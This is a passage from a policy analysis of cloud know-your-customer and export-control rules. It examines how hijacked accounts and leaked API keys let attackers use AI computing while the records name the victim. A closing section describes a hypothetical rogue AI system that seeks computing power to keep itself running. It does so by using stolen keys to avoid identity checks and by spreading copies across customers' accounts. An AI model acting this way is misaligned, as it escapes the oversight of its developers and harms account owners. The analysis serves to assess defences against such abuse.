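The proposed rule defines a customer as a person or entity that "contracts with an IaaS provider to create or maintain" an account, and an account as a "formal business relationship". A hijacker has no contract or business relationship with the provider, so the firm whose key leaked remains the customer, however many machines the hijacker starts.

Providers would also have to identify a customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The hijacker of November 2025 gained full control of an AWS account, which is different from controlling the company that opened it. Commerce asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

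The provider would have to find out whether each customer is a US person, but verify the identities of foreign customers only. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. If a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the text that AGORA reproduces exempts the account from the entire regulation. The rule would therefore not cover a Texas company's account, even if someone in Russia took it over.

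The Department of Commerce makes an exception if the account gains a foreign beneficial owner or if all or part of it is resold to a foreign person. Selling a stolen key to a foreign buyer might technically meet the second condition, but the provider would rarely know about the sale.

A foreign customer could also claim to be American, as Ho Jun Jia did when he opened accounts in Marc Merrill's name. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to find out who the customer was. This standard is looser than the verification Ho would have faced if he had said he was Singaporean, so the rule gives a foreign fraudster a reason to impersonate an American.

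Some customers of hosted models may fall outside the rule. It covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", and a customer who only sends prompts to someone else's model can't do that. The rule would still cover an AWS customer, because the same account can rent machines, but it might not cover a firm that buys access directly from a model's developer. Commerce reads its definition broadly, though, and says it would include proxy services, which forward internet traffic for their customers.

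### What providers would collect, and when they would check again

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would need the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number. It would then use documents, other methods or both to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The 2021 order had also called for national identification numbers, but Commerce left these out because it considered them burdensome and unnecessary.

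The Commerce Department's cost estimate suggests how thorough the check would be. It allows about 20 minutes of a manager's time, costing $39, for each new account. It includes no line for rechecking existing accounts.

The rule would still require some rechecking. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would have to confirm periodically that its information was accurate. A hijacked account would normally pass this check, because the firm's name and address haven't changed and its card still works. Many of the working keys in Truffle Security's survey were years old, and rechecking those firms' details would not have found or disabled them.

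A more promising requirement is an access log, in which the provider would record the network address, date and time whenever someone used or administered a foreign customer's account. The proposed rule connects this log with "ongoing verification" of the customer's "ownership or control" of the account. The provider would also have to ask where the customer planned to use the service.

A provider that compared the log with the customer's planned locations would have a simple way to spot possible hijackings. If a firm said it would work from Lyon and its administrator logged in from Hanoi, the provider could call the firm. But the paragraph that requires the log does not say when the provider must check it, and it lists the log among the things to obtain before opening an account, when there is no activity to record.

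Even then, the alarm would go off for travelling staff and miss a hijacker who connected from a plausible place. AWS's CloudTrail already records IP addresses, so the main effect on AWS might be on how long it keeps them. Providers would have to keep identity records for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed.

Commerce also asked whether providers should request identifying information again when a foreign person accesses an account that has been idle for more than two years. This could hinder a hijacker who takes over a forgotten account, though an account in regular use would never trigger the request. Commerce may have been more concerned with record-keeping than with theft, since two years is also when the provider could delete its file. The provider would first have to notice that the person was foreign, and a hijacker might then be able to answer with details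 found in the account.

The proposed rule mentions customers "whose information may have been compromised". Commerce explains that this covers people whose details someone has used to open a fraudulent account. This provision could have helped Merrill, but someone with a firm's leaked key can use the firm's existing account without opening a fraudulent one.

### Reports on foreign AI training

Commerce would also require providers to report when they know that a foreign person is using, or will use, their service to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. The report would disclose the existence of the training run and give the customer's name, address, payment and contact details, and network addresses. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions separately, possibly including a compute threshold.

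The proposed definition of training covers any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning would count. But the model would also have to meet the technical conditions, and the definition starts at models with "at least tens of billions of parameters". The 12-billion-parameter model in the November 2025 script would probably have been too small unless Commerce had set broader conditions.

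If someone hijacked a foreign firm's account and trained a large enough model on it, the provider's report would name the firm. If the account belonged to a US firm, the provider might not file a report, because the account is exempt from the regulation that contains the reporting duty.

| Account holder | Who trains the model | Whose identity the provider would have verified | Whom the report would name |
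|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign firm | Its own staff | The firm's and its beneficial owners' | The firm |
| Foreign firm | A hijacker | The firm's and its beneficial owners' | The firm |
| US firm | Its own staff | Nobody's, beyond finding that the firm is American | No report |
| US firm | A foreign hijacker | Nobody's, beyond finding that the firm is American | Probably no report |

The last row depends on a literal reading of the exemption. Commerce could argue that a foreign hijacker is a foreign person who "transacts" with the provider. But the proposed rule defines a transaction as a transfer of value, such as paying for a service, and it is unclear whether taking the service without paying would count.

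The provider would also have to know, or have reason to know, what was happening. Commerce defines knowledge to include being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider could not safely ignore obvious signs. A provider that recognised a hijacking would presumably stop it, and could then give the government more useful information than the victim's name.

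Such misleading reports would probably be rare, because a training run big enough to require a report would need far more computing power than any of the hijackers described above are known to have used for AI.

Commerce also raised, but only for comment, the idea of having providers send the government "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious cyber activity. Breaking into a customer's account seems to fit the proposed definition of such activity, so a reporting duty could have covered hijackings directly, whatever the victim's nationality.

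### The exemption for providers that deter abuse

A provider could avoid the identity checks by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) and persuading the Secretary of Commerce that its security practices deter abuse. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb calls the requirements "fairly stringent" and says they include regular updates and employee training. According to Kelly and Saade, the Secretary would also consider whether the provider belonged to a consortium that shares data to detect abuse without exposing customers' private information.

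A good deterrence program might be more useful against hijacked accounts than the identity checks it replaced, because it could respond to what someone does in a correctly verified account. For example, the Department of Commerce asked whether better management of event logs should help a provider qualify. Such a log held the clearest signs of the November 2025 intrusion.

The exemption does not extend to the reports on AI training. An exempt provider would still have to give the government the name and address of a foreign customer who trained a large model, but it would not have had to verify those details, so the report could contain whatever the customer had typed into the sign-up form.

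### The telecommunications committee's objection

In December 2022, the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) to study how foreign attackers abuse American internet infrastructure. The committee's members come from the telecommunications and technology industries, including the kind of company that the rule would regulate. The working draft of its report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, concludes that making cloud providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse. A vote on the draft was on the agenda for the committee's September 2023 call (NSTAC, 2023). The committee passed it unanimously, according to *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (Edwards, 2024).

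The reasons in the draft come from people who briefed the committee. Some said that the attackers who most concern investigators, such as government-backed hacking groups, are the best at getting around identity checks. These groups can pose as Americans by using a US phone number, a US street address and a connection routed through the United States. They can also compromise someone else's infrastructure and work from there.

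Another warning was that identity checks would expand the market for identity fraud, because attackers would want credentials and accounts that seemed legitimate. The trade in verified AI accounts partly supports this, but many of those accounts may be fake sign-ups, and the draft gives no figures on whether identity checks lead to more thefts.

NSTAC also discusses compromised accounts in its section on resellers. One reseller may manage dozens of customers, so an attacker who takes over one administrator's account could reach many of those customers' accounts. The draft suggests that providers require a second login factor for high-risk accounts by default and reduce the number of reseller administrators with access they don't need.

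The Department of Commerce proposed to deal with foreign resellers mainly through identity checks. Each reseller would need its own customer identification program, and the US provider would have to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had failed to maintain one. A reseller that complied fully could still have an administrator's password stolen.

Other objections in the draft concern the rule's side effects. Attackers might move to foreign providers that don't cooperate with US investigators. People under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their details would reach local security agencies, and Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei might gain customers. European allies might see the checks as a new form of American surveillance.

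NSTAC was responding to the 2021 order, including its requirement for national identification numbers. Commerce dropped that requirement in the proposal it issued four months after the committee's September call. The change addresses part of the privacy objection but not the argument that attackers would evade the checks.

The committee admits that its evidence was thin. It received no rigorous studies of the trade-offs between possible approaches, and it found the scale of abuse poorly understood and documented. It says this made it hard to estimate the value of possible solutions. At least one government official who briefed the committee also had no data on whether identity checks would be useful. The finding that the checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse is therefore a judgement by people from an industry that would have to pay for them, though it may still be right.

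Similar doubts had come up in 2021, when Commerce asked the public how to carry out the order and received 21 comments. According to the Department's summary, commenters generally supported verifying prospective customers, though most wanted the Department to weigh the costs. Some thought any such rule would fail because malicious actors know how to avoid verification. The summary does not mention compromised accounts.

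### Managing risk over an account's life

Kelly and Saade favor the exemption over the identity checks. They consider checks at sign-up expensive and of little use, so they want providers to manage risk for as long as an account exists. They propose that American cloud companies of all sizes form a consortium to detect abuse, and later admit reputable foreign providers and then security firms.

The consortium would use federated learning, which lets several organisations train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Each provider would train the model on its own customers' activity and share only the resulting updates to the model. Providers could then use the shared model to look for patterns too faint to notice in one company's data.

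The documented hijackings support part of this plan. AWS recognised the November 2025 mining campaign by comparing several customers' accounts, and a consortium could do the same across companies. That might have helped against Storm-2139, which allegedly had tools for Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

Kelly and Saade acknowledge that malicious actors' accounts may sit idle for long periods or show ordinary activity. A hijacked account is even harder to detect because the real customer is using it too. The eight-GPU machine in the Sysdig case ran for only five minutes, and at an AI company a run that short could easily have been a test. A fast hijacker may also finish before anyone can compare patterns across companies.

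The plan would suit the providers, including Microsoft, which paid for part of the work. They would avoid the identity checks and have a grace period while they tried to qualify for the exemption. Kelly and Saade also advise against making government agencies standing members of the consortium, so officials might learn less from it than from identity records.

It is hard to tell whether the checks would be as expensive as Kelly and Saade suggest. The Department of Commerce estimates that they would cost the industry between $77,880 and $71.5 million a year. For the lower figure, the department assumes 20 providers with 100 new foreign accounts each, which seems far too few accounts for companies the size of AWS or Microsoft. For the higher figure, it assumes 1,000 accounts at each of 1,837 firms, most of them telecommunications resellers that the rule probably wouldn't affect.

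### When the records name a victim

The government's case for the rule does not depend on catching hijackers. O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser when Trump signed the order, said it would close a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The proposed rule is also stated to help law enforcement obtain records about foreign customers. If every provider checked identities, attackers who move from one rented server to the next would need a convincing new identity each time. That would cost money, might leave evidence, and would probably lead some casual abusers to give up.

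Identity records could help investigators find hijackers, because hijackers also rent servers of their own. Storm-2139's software, for example, relied on a computer at an AWS address. If one of the network's alleged creators or providers, who appear to live outside the United States, had rented that computer directly, the proposed rule would have required AWS to verify that person's identity. Microsoft or the police could then have sought the name through a court. The records would not have identified a renter who used a convincing false identity or another hijacked account, but both take more effort than signing up honestly.

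The records for the hijacked account itself identify the victim. Investigators can use them to warn the firm, ask for its logs and find out which key leaked. Commerce cites the difficulty of identifying cyberattack victims as one reason for the rule. But a provider can usually reach a customer it bills. In the 2019 workshop leak, AWS phoned the developer within minutes, and verifying the developer's identity beforehand would not have sped up the call.

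A verified identity could also slow an investigation. An investigator who traces an attack to a firm's account, opened with genuine identity documents and a working payment card, seems to have a strong lead and may need time to establish that the firm did nothing wrong. An unfamiliar IP address in the access log could help clear the firm.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains that the proposed rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit cloud transactions with particular foreign people or countries. Such a ban would apply to opening or maintaining an account, but a person in a banned country who buys a stolen key does neither. The ban would make a key to an unrestricted customer's account more valuable to that person.

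## Customer checks designed for AI training: compute thresholds and export rules

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required the same identity check for every foreign cloud customer, whether they ran a small website or an AI laboratory. Other proposals focus on the few customers who use enough computing to train a leading AI model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes a detailed version of this approach.

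### The Egan and Heim proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require KYC from companies that sell AI computing. The full check would apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting initially at about the total FLOP used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total FLOP without looking at its code or data.

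A customer above the threshold might have to supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and lists of its directors and board members. The provider would also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers for key staff and beneficial owners, and check the details against official registries. This is much more than the 2024 proposal required. The provider would then ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it.

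The provider would keep monitoring customers after they passed the checks, comparing their use with their stated purpose by looking at chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips were networked. It would question a customer who had promised only to run a finished model but seemed to be training one. Network addresses in a country of concern, or large flows of data to or from one, could be among the reasons for reporting a customer to the government.

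Some of this monitoring could expose a hijacker, but Egan and Heim don't mention hijacked accounts in their main text or in their appendix on limitations. The appendix covers two other difficulties: nobody knows a customer's total FLOP until the customer has used it, and providers can't see exactly what customers do with their machines.

They come closest to the subject of compromised accounts in two passing suggestions. They suggest that officials could search the dark web for underhand resale of AI computing. They also suggest that, if the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House became mandatory, providers could ask customers to confirm that they met the cybersecurity standards. Asking this would do more against stolen keys than asking for a director's home address, provided someone checked the answer.

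Egan and Heim also explain in the appendix why they expect providers to recognise a large customer in advance. GPUs are scarce, a frontier developer needs thousands of them in one connected cluster, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiating with a sales team. This is also good protection against hijackers. A stranger with a stolen key can start one machine without speaking to anyone, but an order for thousands would probably prompt the provider to call the customer's usual contact.

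For customers whose needs grow gradually, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At that price, the first warning would come after roughly $25 million of computing, and most customers with hijacked accounts would have seen the bill long before then.

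### Many accounts with one owner, and many accounts with many owners

Egan and Heim worry most about "structuring", a term from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. Regulators barely enforced the reporting duty until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks then reported far more, and customers put more effort into evasion.

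An AI developer could similarly split a training project among several cloud accounts. Three accounts, each with a third of the work, would be enough to stay below even the 50% warning. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers, and would have them compare information with one another. They suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

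This could work because the accounts have something in common, such as a beneficial owner, a payment card or an office address. If the developer has hidden behind shell companies, investigators can try to find out who owns those companies.

Hijacked accounts may have nothing in common in the customer records. If a hijacker spread a $50 million training run over 300 real customers, each account would be used for about $167,000 of it, or a third of one per cent of the threshold. The customers would have different owners, cards and addresses, all genuine. Comparing customer lists would find some firms that use two clouds for ordinary reasons, but nothing linking the 300.

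The provider would also add the hijacker's FLOP to the victims' totals, and nobody would keep a total for the hijacker. A victim close to the threshold might then have to explain a training run it knew nothing about.

Providers would have to compare activity across accounts, as AWS did among its own customers during the November 2025 mining campaign. They could use Egan and Heim's information-sharing scheme to share network addresses and start-up scripts as well as names, but Egan and Heim designed it to find developers who buy computing from several companies. The scheme would also have to cover small customers, whom a threshold is meant to exempt.

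### How far one stolen machine is from the thresholds

Lawmakers already use the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is "general-purpose". General-purpose models have lighter duties than those with systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

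The US government also briefly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 export control on unpublished models trained with at least that many. The Commerce Department removed the control in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

These laws put duties on the companies that develop the models and don't require cloud providers to identify anyone. They still help in judging the scale of what a hijacker could do. The eight-chip A100 machine that the November 2025 hijacker started would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at 40% of its peak speed.

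| Threshold | Machine-days needed | Machines for a 90-day run | Cost at $21.96 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU, general-purpose model) | 1,160 | 13 | $610,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 116,000 | 1,290 | $61 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | 1.16 million | 12,900 | $610 million |

A hijacker could reach the lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP. Okta reported that one organisation was billed nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. That bill was for AI services, but the same money would rent enough of these machines to pass the threshold. The hijacker would need 13 of them in an account whose owner didn't check the bill for three months, which is unlikely but more plausible than the scenarios in the other two rows.

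Ho Jun Jia obtained about $5.4 million of computing under false identities, the most in any case above. At the A100 price in the table, that would buy about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one.

So a hijacker is very unlikely to train a frontier model on stolen machines, but could fine-tune smaller ones. Two hours on the hijacked machine is enough to fine-tune a 12-billion-parameter model and uses roughly one 14,000th of the lowest threshold. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One machine wouldn't have enough memory to train all of that model's parameters, but four could finish in about 30 hours for around $2,600.

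Running a finished model doesn't count towards these training thresholds, however long it runs. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the hijacked machine ran at a tenth of its peak speed, which is realistic for this kind of work, it could produce about 150 million tokens a day. Egan and Heim exclude running models from their proposal but suggest that later policy might cover it.

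A check that starts at any of these thresholds would therefore miss the jobs that hijackers can run. Such a threshold might still be sensible if the main concern is frontier training, since a lower one would burden thousands of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme wouldn't catch every dangerous model, because some need little computing power.

### Faster chips

The table uses A100s, which are several generations old. The H100s that the November 2025 hijacker failed to get are about 3.2 times as fast. On machines with eight H100s each, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 360,000 machine-days, or 4,000 machines for 90 days. Machines with eight of NVIDIA's later B200 chips are a little more than twice as fast, so about 1,800 would be enough to finish in the same time.

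Reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold with B200s would take about 180 machines running for 90 days. The attackers in the November 2025 mining campaign set a combined target of 280 machines across 14 scaling groups, so 180 no longer seems implausible as a number alone. But most of the machines they targeted were not the newest GPU machines, and AWS didn't report how many started. Newer machines also cost more per hour, so using them reduces the bill proportionally less than it reduces the number of machines.

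Frontier developers get the faster chips too. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected the computing needed for leading models to keep doubling every six to 12 months. A fixed threshold therefore becomes easier to reach, while anyone who depends on the computing available in a compromised account falls further behind the frontier.

### Pooled accounts

Ukrainian police said that the man they arrested in January 2024 had broken into 1,500 accounts. If each account had supplied one machine with eight A100s, the machines together would have performed about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. In theory, they would have passed the lowest threshold within a day and the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 77 days.

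In practice, many of those accounts would have little or no GPU quota, and the machines would lack the fast connections that large training runs need. Slow connections are less of a problem for some training methods, which let distant machines exchange data less often, but the hijacker would still have to keep using hundreds of stolen accounts for weeks without a customer complaining.

Pooling suits other parts of AI development better. Developers increasingly train models by having many copies attempt problems and then rewarding the successful attempts. These copies can run separately, as can copies producing synthetic text. A hijacker could use scattered machines for these tasks and do the rest on a small cluster elsewhere. This still wouldn't produce a frontier model, but it would make stolen machines more useful than one would expect from the interconnection problem alone.

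### A company that already has the cluster

The figures above are least reassuring when the theft is from an AI company. Suppose a company rents 10,000 H100s, and a hijacker gets credentials that can schedule work on all of them. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster performs about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It would pass 10²³ FLOP in seven hours, 10²⁵ in 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days.

The hijacker couldn't use the whole cluster for long, because the company's own researchers would notice that their jobs had stopped. Using 1% of it would be easier to hide. A hundred H100s would pass 10²³ FLOP in 29 days, and a company with 10,000 of them might blame the missing capacity on failed jobs or poor scheduling.

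Egan and Heim's check would help least with this customer, even though it would be at its most thorough and the provider would know the directors' home addresses. The customer would already be above the threshold, so no new warning would go off. Monitoring for unexpected training would probably flag nothing, since the company trains models every day. The sales team would see no unusual order to question, because the company had reserved the chips itself.

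A thief with that much access might copy the company's finished model instead of training one. That would give the thief the result of the whole training run, and the copy could run on far fewer chips than training requires. At a frontier developer, the cluster's credentials may matter more for the files they expose than for the chip-hours.

### The 2026 conditions on chip sales to China

Export rules, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict who may receive advanced chips. A data centre can sell the use of its chips over the internet, so BIS has had to decide how to treat users who never receive the chips themselves.

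*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS had normally refused licences to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including enough supply for American customers and independent testing of the chips.

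Two of the conditions concern remote users. The company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent "unauthorized remote access", and the exporter must list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The receiving facility must also manage and limit the computing it rents to customers, for both training and running models, to stop unauthorised users from accessing the chips.

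BIS's example of an unauthorized party is one that export rules already prohibit, such as a company on a restricted list, although the words "unauthorized remote access" also fit a hijacker. The main safeguard is again to check customers. If a weapons laboratory on a restricted list bought the password of a researcher at an approved Chinese university, the university would still pass the screening, and its name would be on the exporter's list.

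The duty to limit rented computing is more promising, because a facility could meet it by requiring a second login factor, issuing short-lived credentials and setting alerts for unusual jobs. The rule's preamble doesn't specify which measures BIS expects. The exporter's application must list the recipient's KYC and physical security measures, but physical security doesn't stop a hijacker who uses the chips remotely.

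BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of what applicants certify. To check for stolen access, it would need to inspect a Chinese data centre's login records, and it is unclear how often American officials could do that.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS has traditionally not treated cloud computing as an export, because the customer receives no chip. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

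The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as access to a controlled item by "a foreign person" through a network, from a location other than the item's, where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition doesn't require a contract or an account in the user's name. A foreign hijacker who runs jobs on controlled chips would fit it, whereas the customer identification checks proposed in 2024 would have identified only the firm whose key had leaked.

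That would change little for the hijacker, who is already breaking computer-crime laws, but the bill might also create duties for others. It covers providing remote access as well as obtaining it, and its definition includes access on a "negligent basis". If a firm left a key in public code and someone in Iran used it to run H100s, BIS might argue that the firm had negligently provided access. It might argue the same about a cloud provider that ignored a week of alerts.

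The bill's text doesn't specify whose negligence counts. Read literally, the word describes how the foreign person gains access, but it is difficult to break into an account negligently. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reads the word as requiring at least a negligent level of knowledge that remote access is taking place, and notes that BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items, countries and users to control. A duty to guard against stolen access would have to come from those regulations. The bill also doesn't change the standard for criminal liability.

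The four members who spoke in the House debate focused on rental, and none mentioned stolen accounts. Representative Bill Huizenga summed it up as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". One of the four, a cosponsor, said the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, though the definition covers any foreign person.

Two senators introduced a companion bill on December 17, 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November 2026 (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). If it is not enacted before a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig,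 *Defense Readout*, 2026), the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Freshfields suggested in July that they might attach it to the annual defence bill.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries.

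An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The rule still applies after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on such a customer needs permission too.

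BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 scores about 5,000. The limit is 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is also equal to about 300 machines like the one in the November 2025 intrusion.

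TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, whereas the EU and state thresholds measure the total computing that has gone into a model. A company renting just under the TPP limit and running at 40% of peak speed would pass 10²³ FLOP in four days and 10²⁵ in a little over a year, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

A hijacker would rarely come near the limit. Even if all 280 machines in the mining campaign's scaling groups had had eight A100s each, they would have stayed just below it. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, but an exporter would seldom have reason to suspect that a stranger was using a data centre customer's account.

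Exporters must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control its customers. If the data centre won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers companies for which the data centre's customers train or provide models. This should catch some front companies, because they have arrangements with whoever they act for. A hijacking victim has no arrangement with the hijacker, so its truthful answers about its owners and clients would not reveal the hijacker.

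| Measure | Status | What it looks at | A hijacker in an approved customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on chip sales to China | In force since January 15, 2026 | The recipient's customer checks and a list of remote users | Prohibited in principle, but listed under the victim's name |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House; not law by mid-November 2026 | Access by a foreign person | Covered if foreign, but any duty to prevent it depends on later regulations |
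| Rule on foreign data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 | Large amounts of computing provided to companies from restricted countries | Probably outside the rule, and usually too small to matter |

The last rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of it, since BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed new authority.

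Restrictions on renting could make stolen access more attractive, but probably not much at this scale. A Chinese company can still rent up to the limit abroad without triggering this licence requirement, which is far more computing power than any known hijacker has obtained for AI work. Stolen accounts would be a poor substitute for a company that wants more than 750 H100s. The incentive is stronger for people who may need only one machine but whom export rules or sanctions bar altogether.

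### When an AI system wants the computing

Egan and Heim also note in a footnote that an AI model might behave like a computer worm and seek more computing power, for instance to run copies of itself. They say providers should make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system can't simply sign up.

Identity checks would help against a fake sign-up. An AI system has no passport or company registration, so it would have to forge them or persuade a person to act for it, and a careful check might expose either. With a stolen key, it could avoid the check, because the account would belong to a legitimate legal entity that had already passed.

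Every step in the November 2025 intrusion, from finding the keys to starting the GPU machine, consisted of reading files and sending text commands. Nobody had to show a face, sign a contract or supply a payment card, so the intrusion involved none of the obstacles that a legal-entity check creates for an AI system.

An AI system acting only to keep itself running would also need much less computing power than one training a successor. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 GB at 16-bit precision, and the hijacked machine had 320 GB of GPU memory. The system would need a copy of its own parameters, which it could download if the developer had published them and would otherwise have to steal. One machine would then be enough to run it, and that use would not count toward any training threshold.

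The activity log would show much the same signs as with a human hijacker, such as an unfamiliar network address, a new administrator, and a GPU machine that nobody at the firm had ordered. Shutting down that machine might not end the incident, because the system could have started copies in other customers' accounts, and each provider would see only the accounts on its own cloud.

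## Which controls would have stopped which case

In 2026, strangers ran up large charges by using AI models on several customers' accounts. Three developers in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month. In February, someone used their API key to incur $82,314 in Gemini charges within two days, according to Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. METR, the AI testing nonprofit, lost $600,000 in credits after someone stole its key in March, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. Nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it presumably didn't receive an alarming bill.

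Davis, an Australian developer, woke up to a bill for $18,391 even though nobody had stolen his Gemini key. Months earlier he had published a small program on Google's cloud with the key stored inside it. Highload's *Прокинувся в боргах*, an article in Ukrainian, explains that someone found the program's public web address and sent it more than 60,000 requests. Google's software attached Davis's key to each one.

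The table compares these incidents with the main cases above. Providers haven't published their customer records, so the last column is inferred from who held each account.

| Case | How access was gained | What ran | How quickly | Who noticed | Identity on the customer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS intrusion, November 2025 | Keys in public storage | 13 model calls and an eight-GPU machine | New administrator in 11 minutes | Unknown; Sysdig reconstructed it | The victim firm |
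| AWS mining campaign, November 2025 | Valid credentials, source unknown | Mining | Miners running within 10 minutes | AWS | Real, unrelated customers |
| Azure tenants, 2023 study | Probably leaked passwords | Mining, often on GPUs | Machines in several subscriptions within 3 hours, in one case | Unknown; Microsoft investigated | Real organisations |
| Mykolaiv arrest, 2024 | Guessed passwords | Mining | Unknown; mining began in 2021 | The provider | Real customers |
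| Permiso's decoy, 2024 | Key published on GitHub | 75,000 model calls | First attempt within minutes | AWS | Permiso |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Keys from public sources | Prohibited images | Unknown | Microsoft | Customers who had passed an AI check |
| METR, 2026 | Stolen API key | AI models | Weeks before anyone noticed | Unknown | METR |
| Mexican developers, 2026 | Stolen API key | AI models | $82,314 in 48 hours | The developers | The developers' firm |
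| Davis, 2026 | His own public program | AI models | Overnight | Davis | Davis |
| React2Shell, 2025 | Software flaw | Mining on machines already running | About 48 hours after disclosure | Google reported it | Real customers |
| Ho Jun Jia, 2017–18 | Fake sign-ups | Mining | Several months | Unknown | People whose identities he had stolen |

Only Ho's accounts were registered to the wrong person. In the other cases, a control would have had to work inside an account the provider had already accepted, and in the two AWS cases it would have had about ten minutes to act.

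### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft says its research shows MFA can block more than 99.2% of account compromise attacks. This vendor figure probably reflects mostly attacks using guessed or leaked passwords, which MFA blocks best. The man arrested in Mykolaiv allegedly guessed passwords, and nearly all the hijacked users in the 2023 Azure study lacked a second factor. MFA would probably have stopped most of those hijackings.

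The three big American cloud providers now require MFA for some logins. In June 2025, AWS finished extending its requirement to root users of every account type (AWS, 2025). Google Cloud is phasing in its requirement by account type.

| Provider | Who must use a second factor | What the requirement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Root users | IAM users, unless the customer requires it; access keys |
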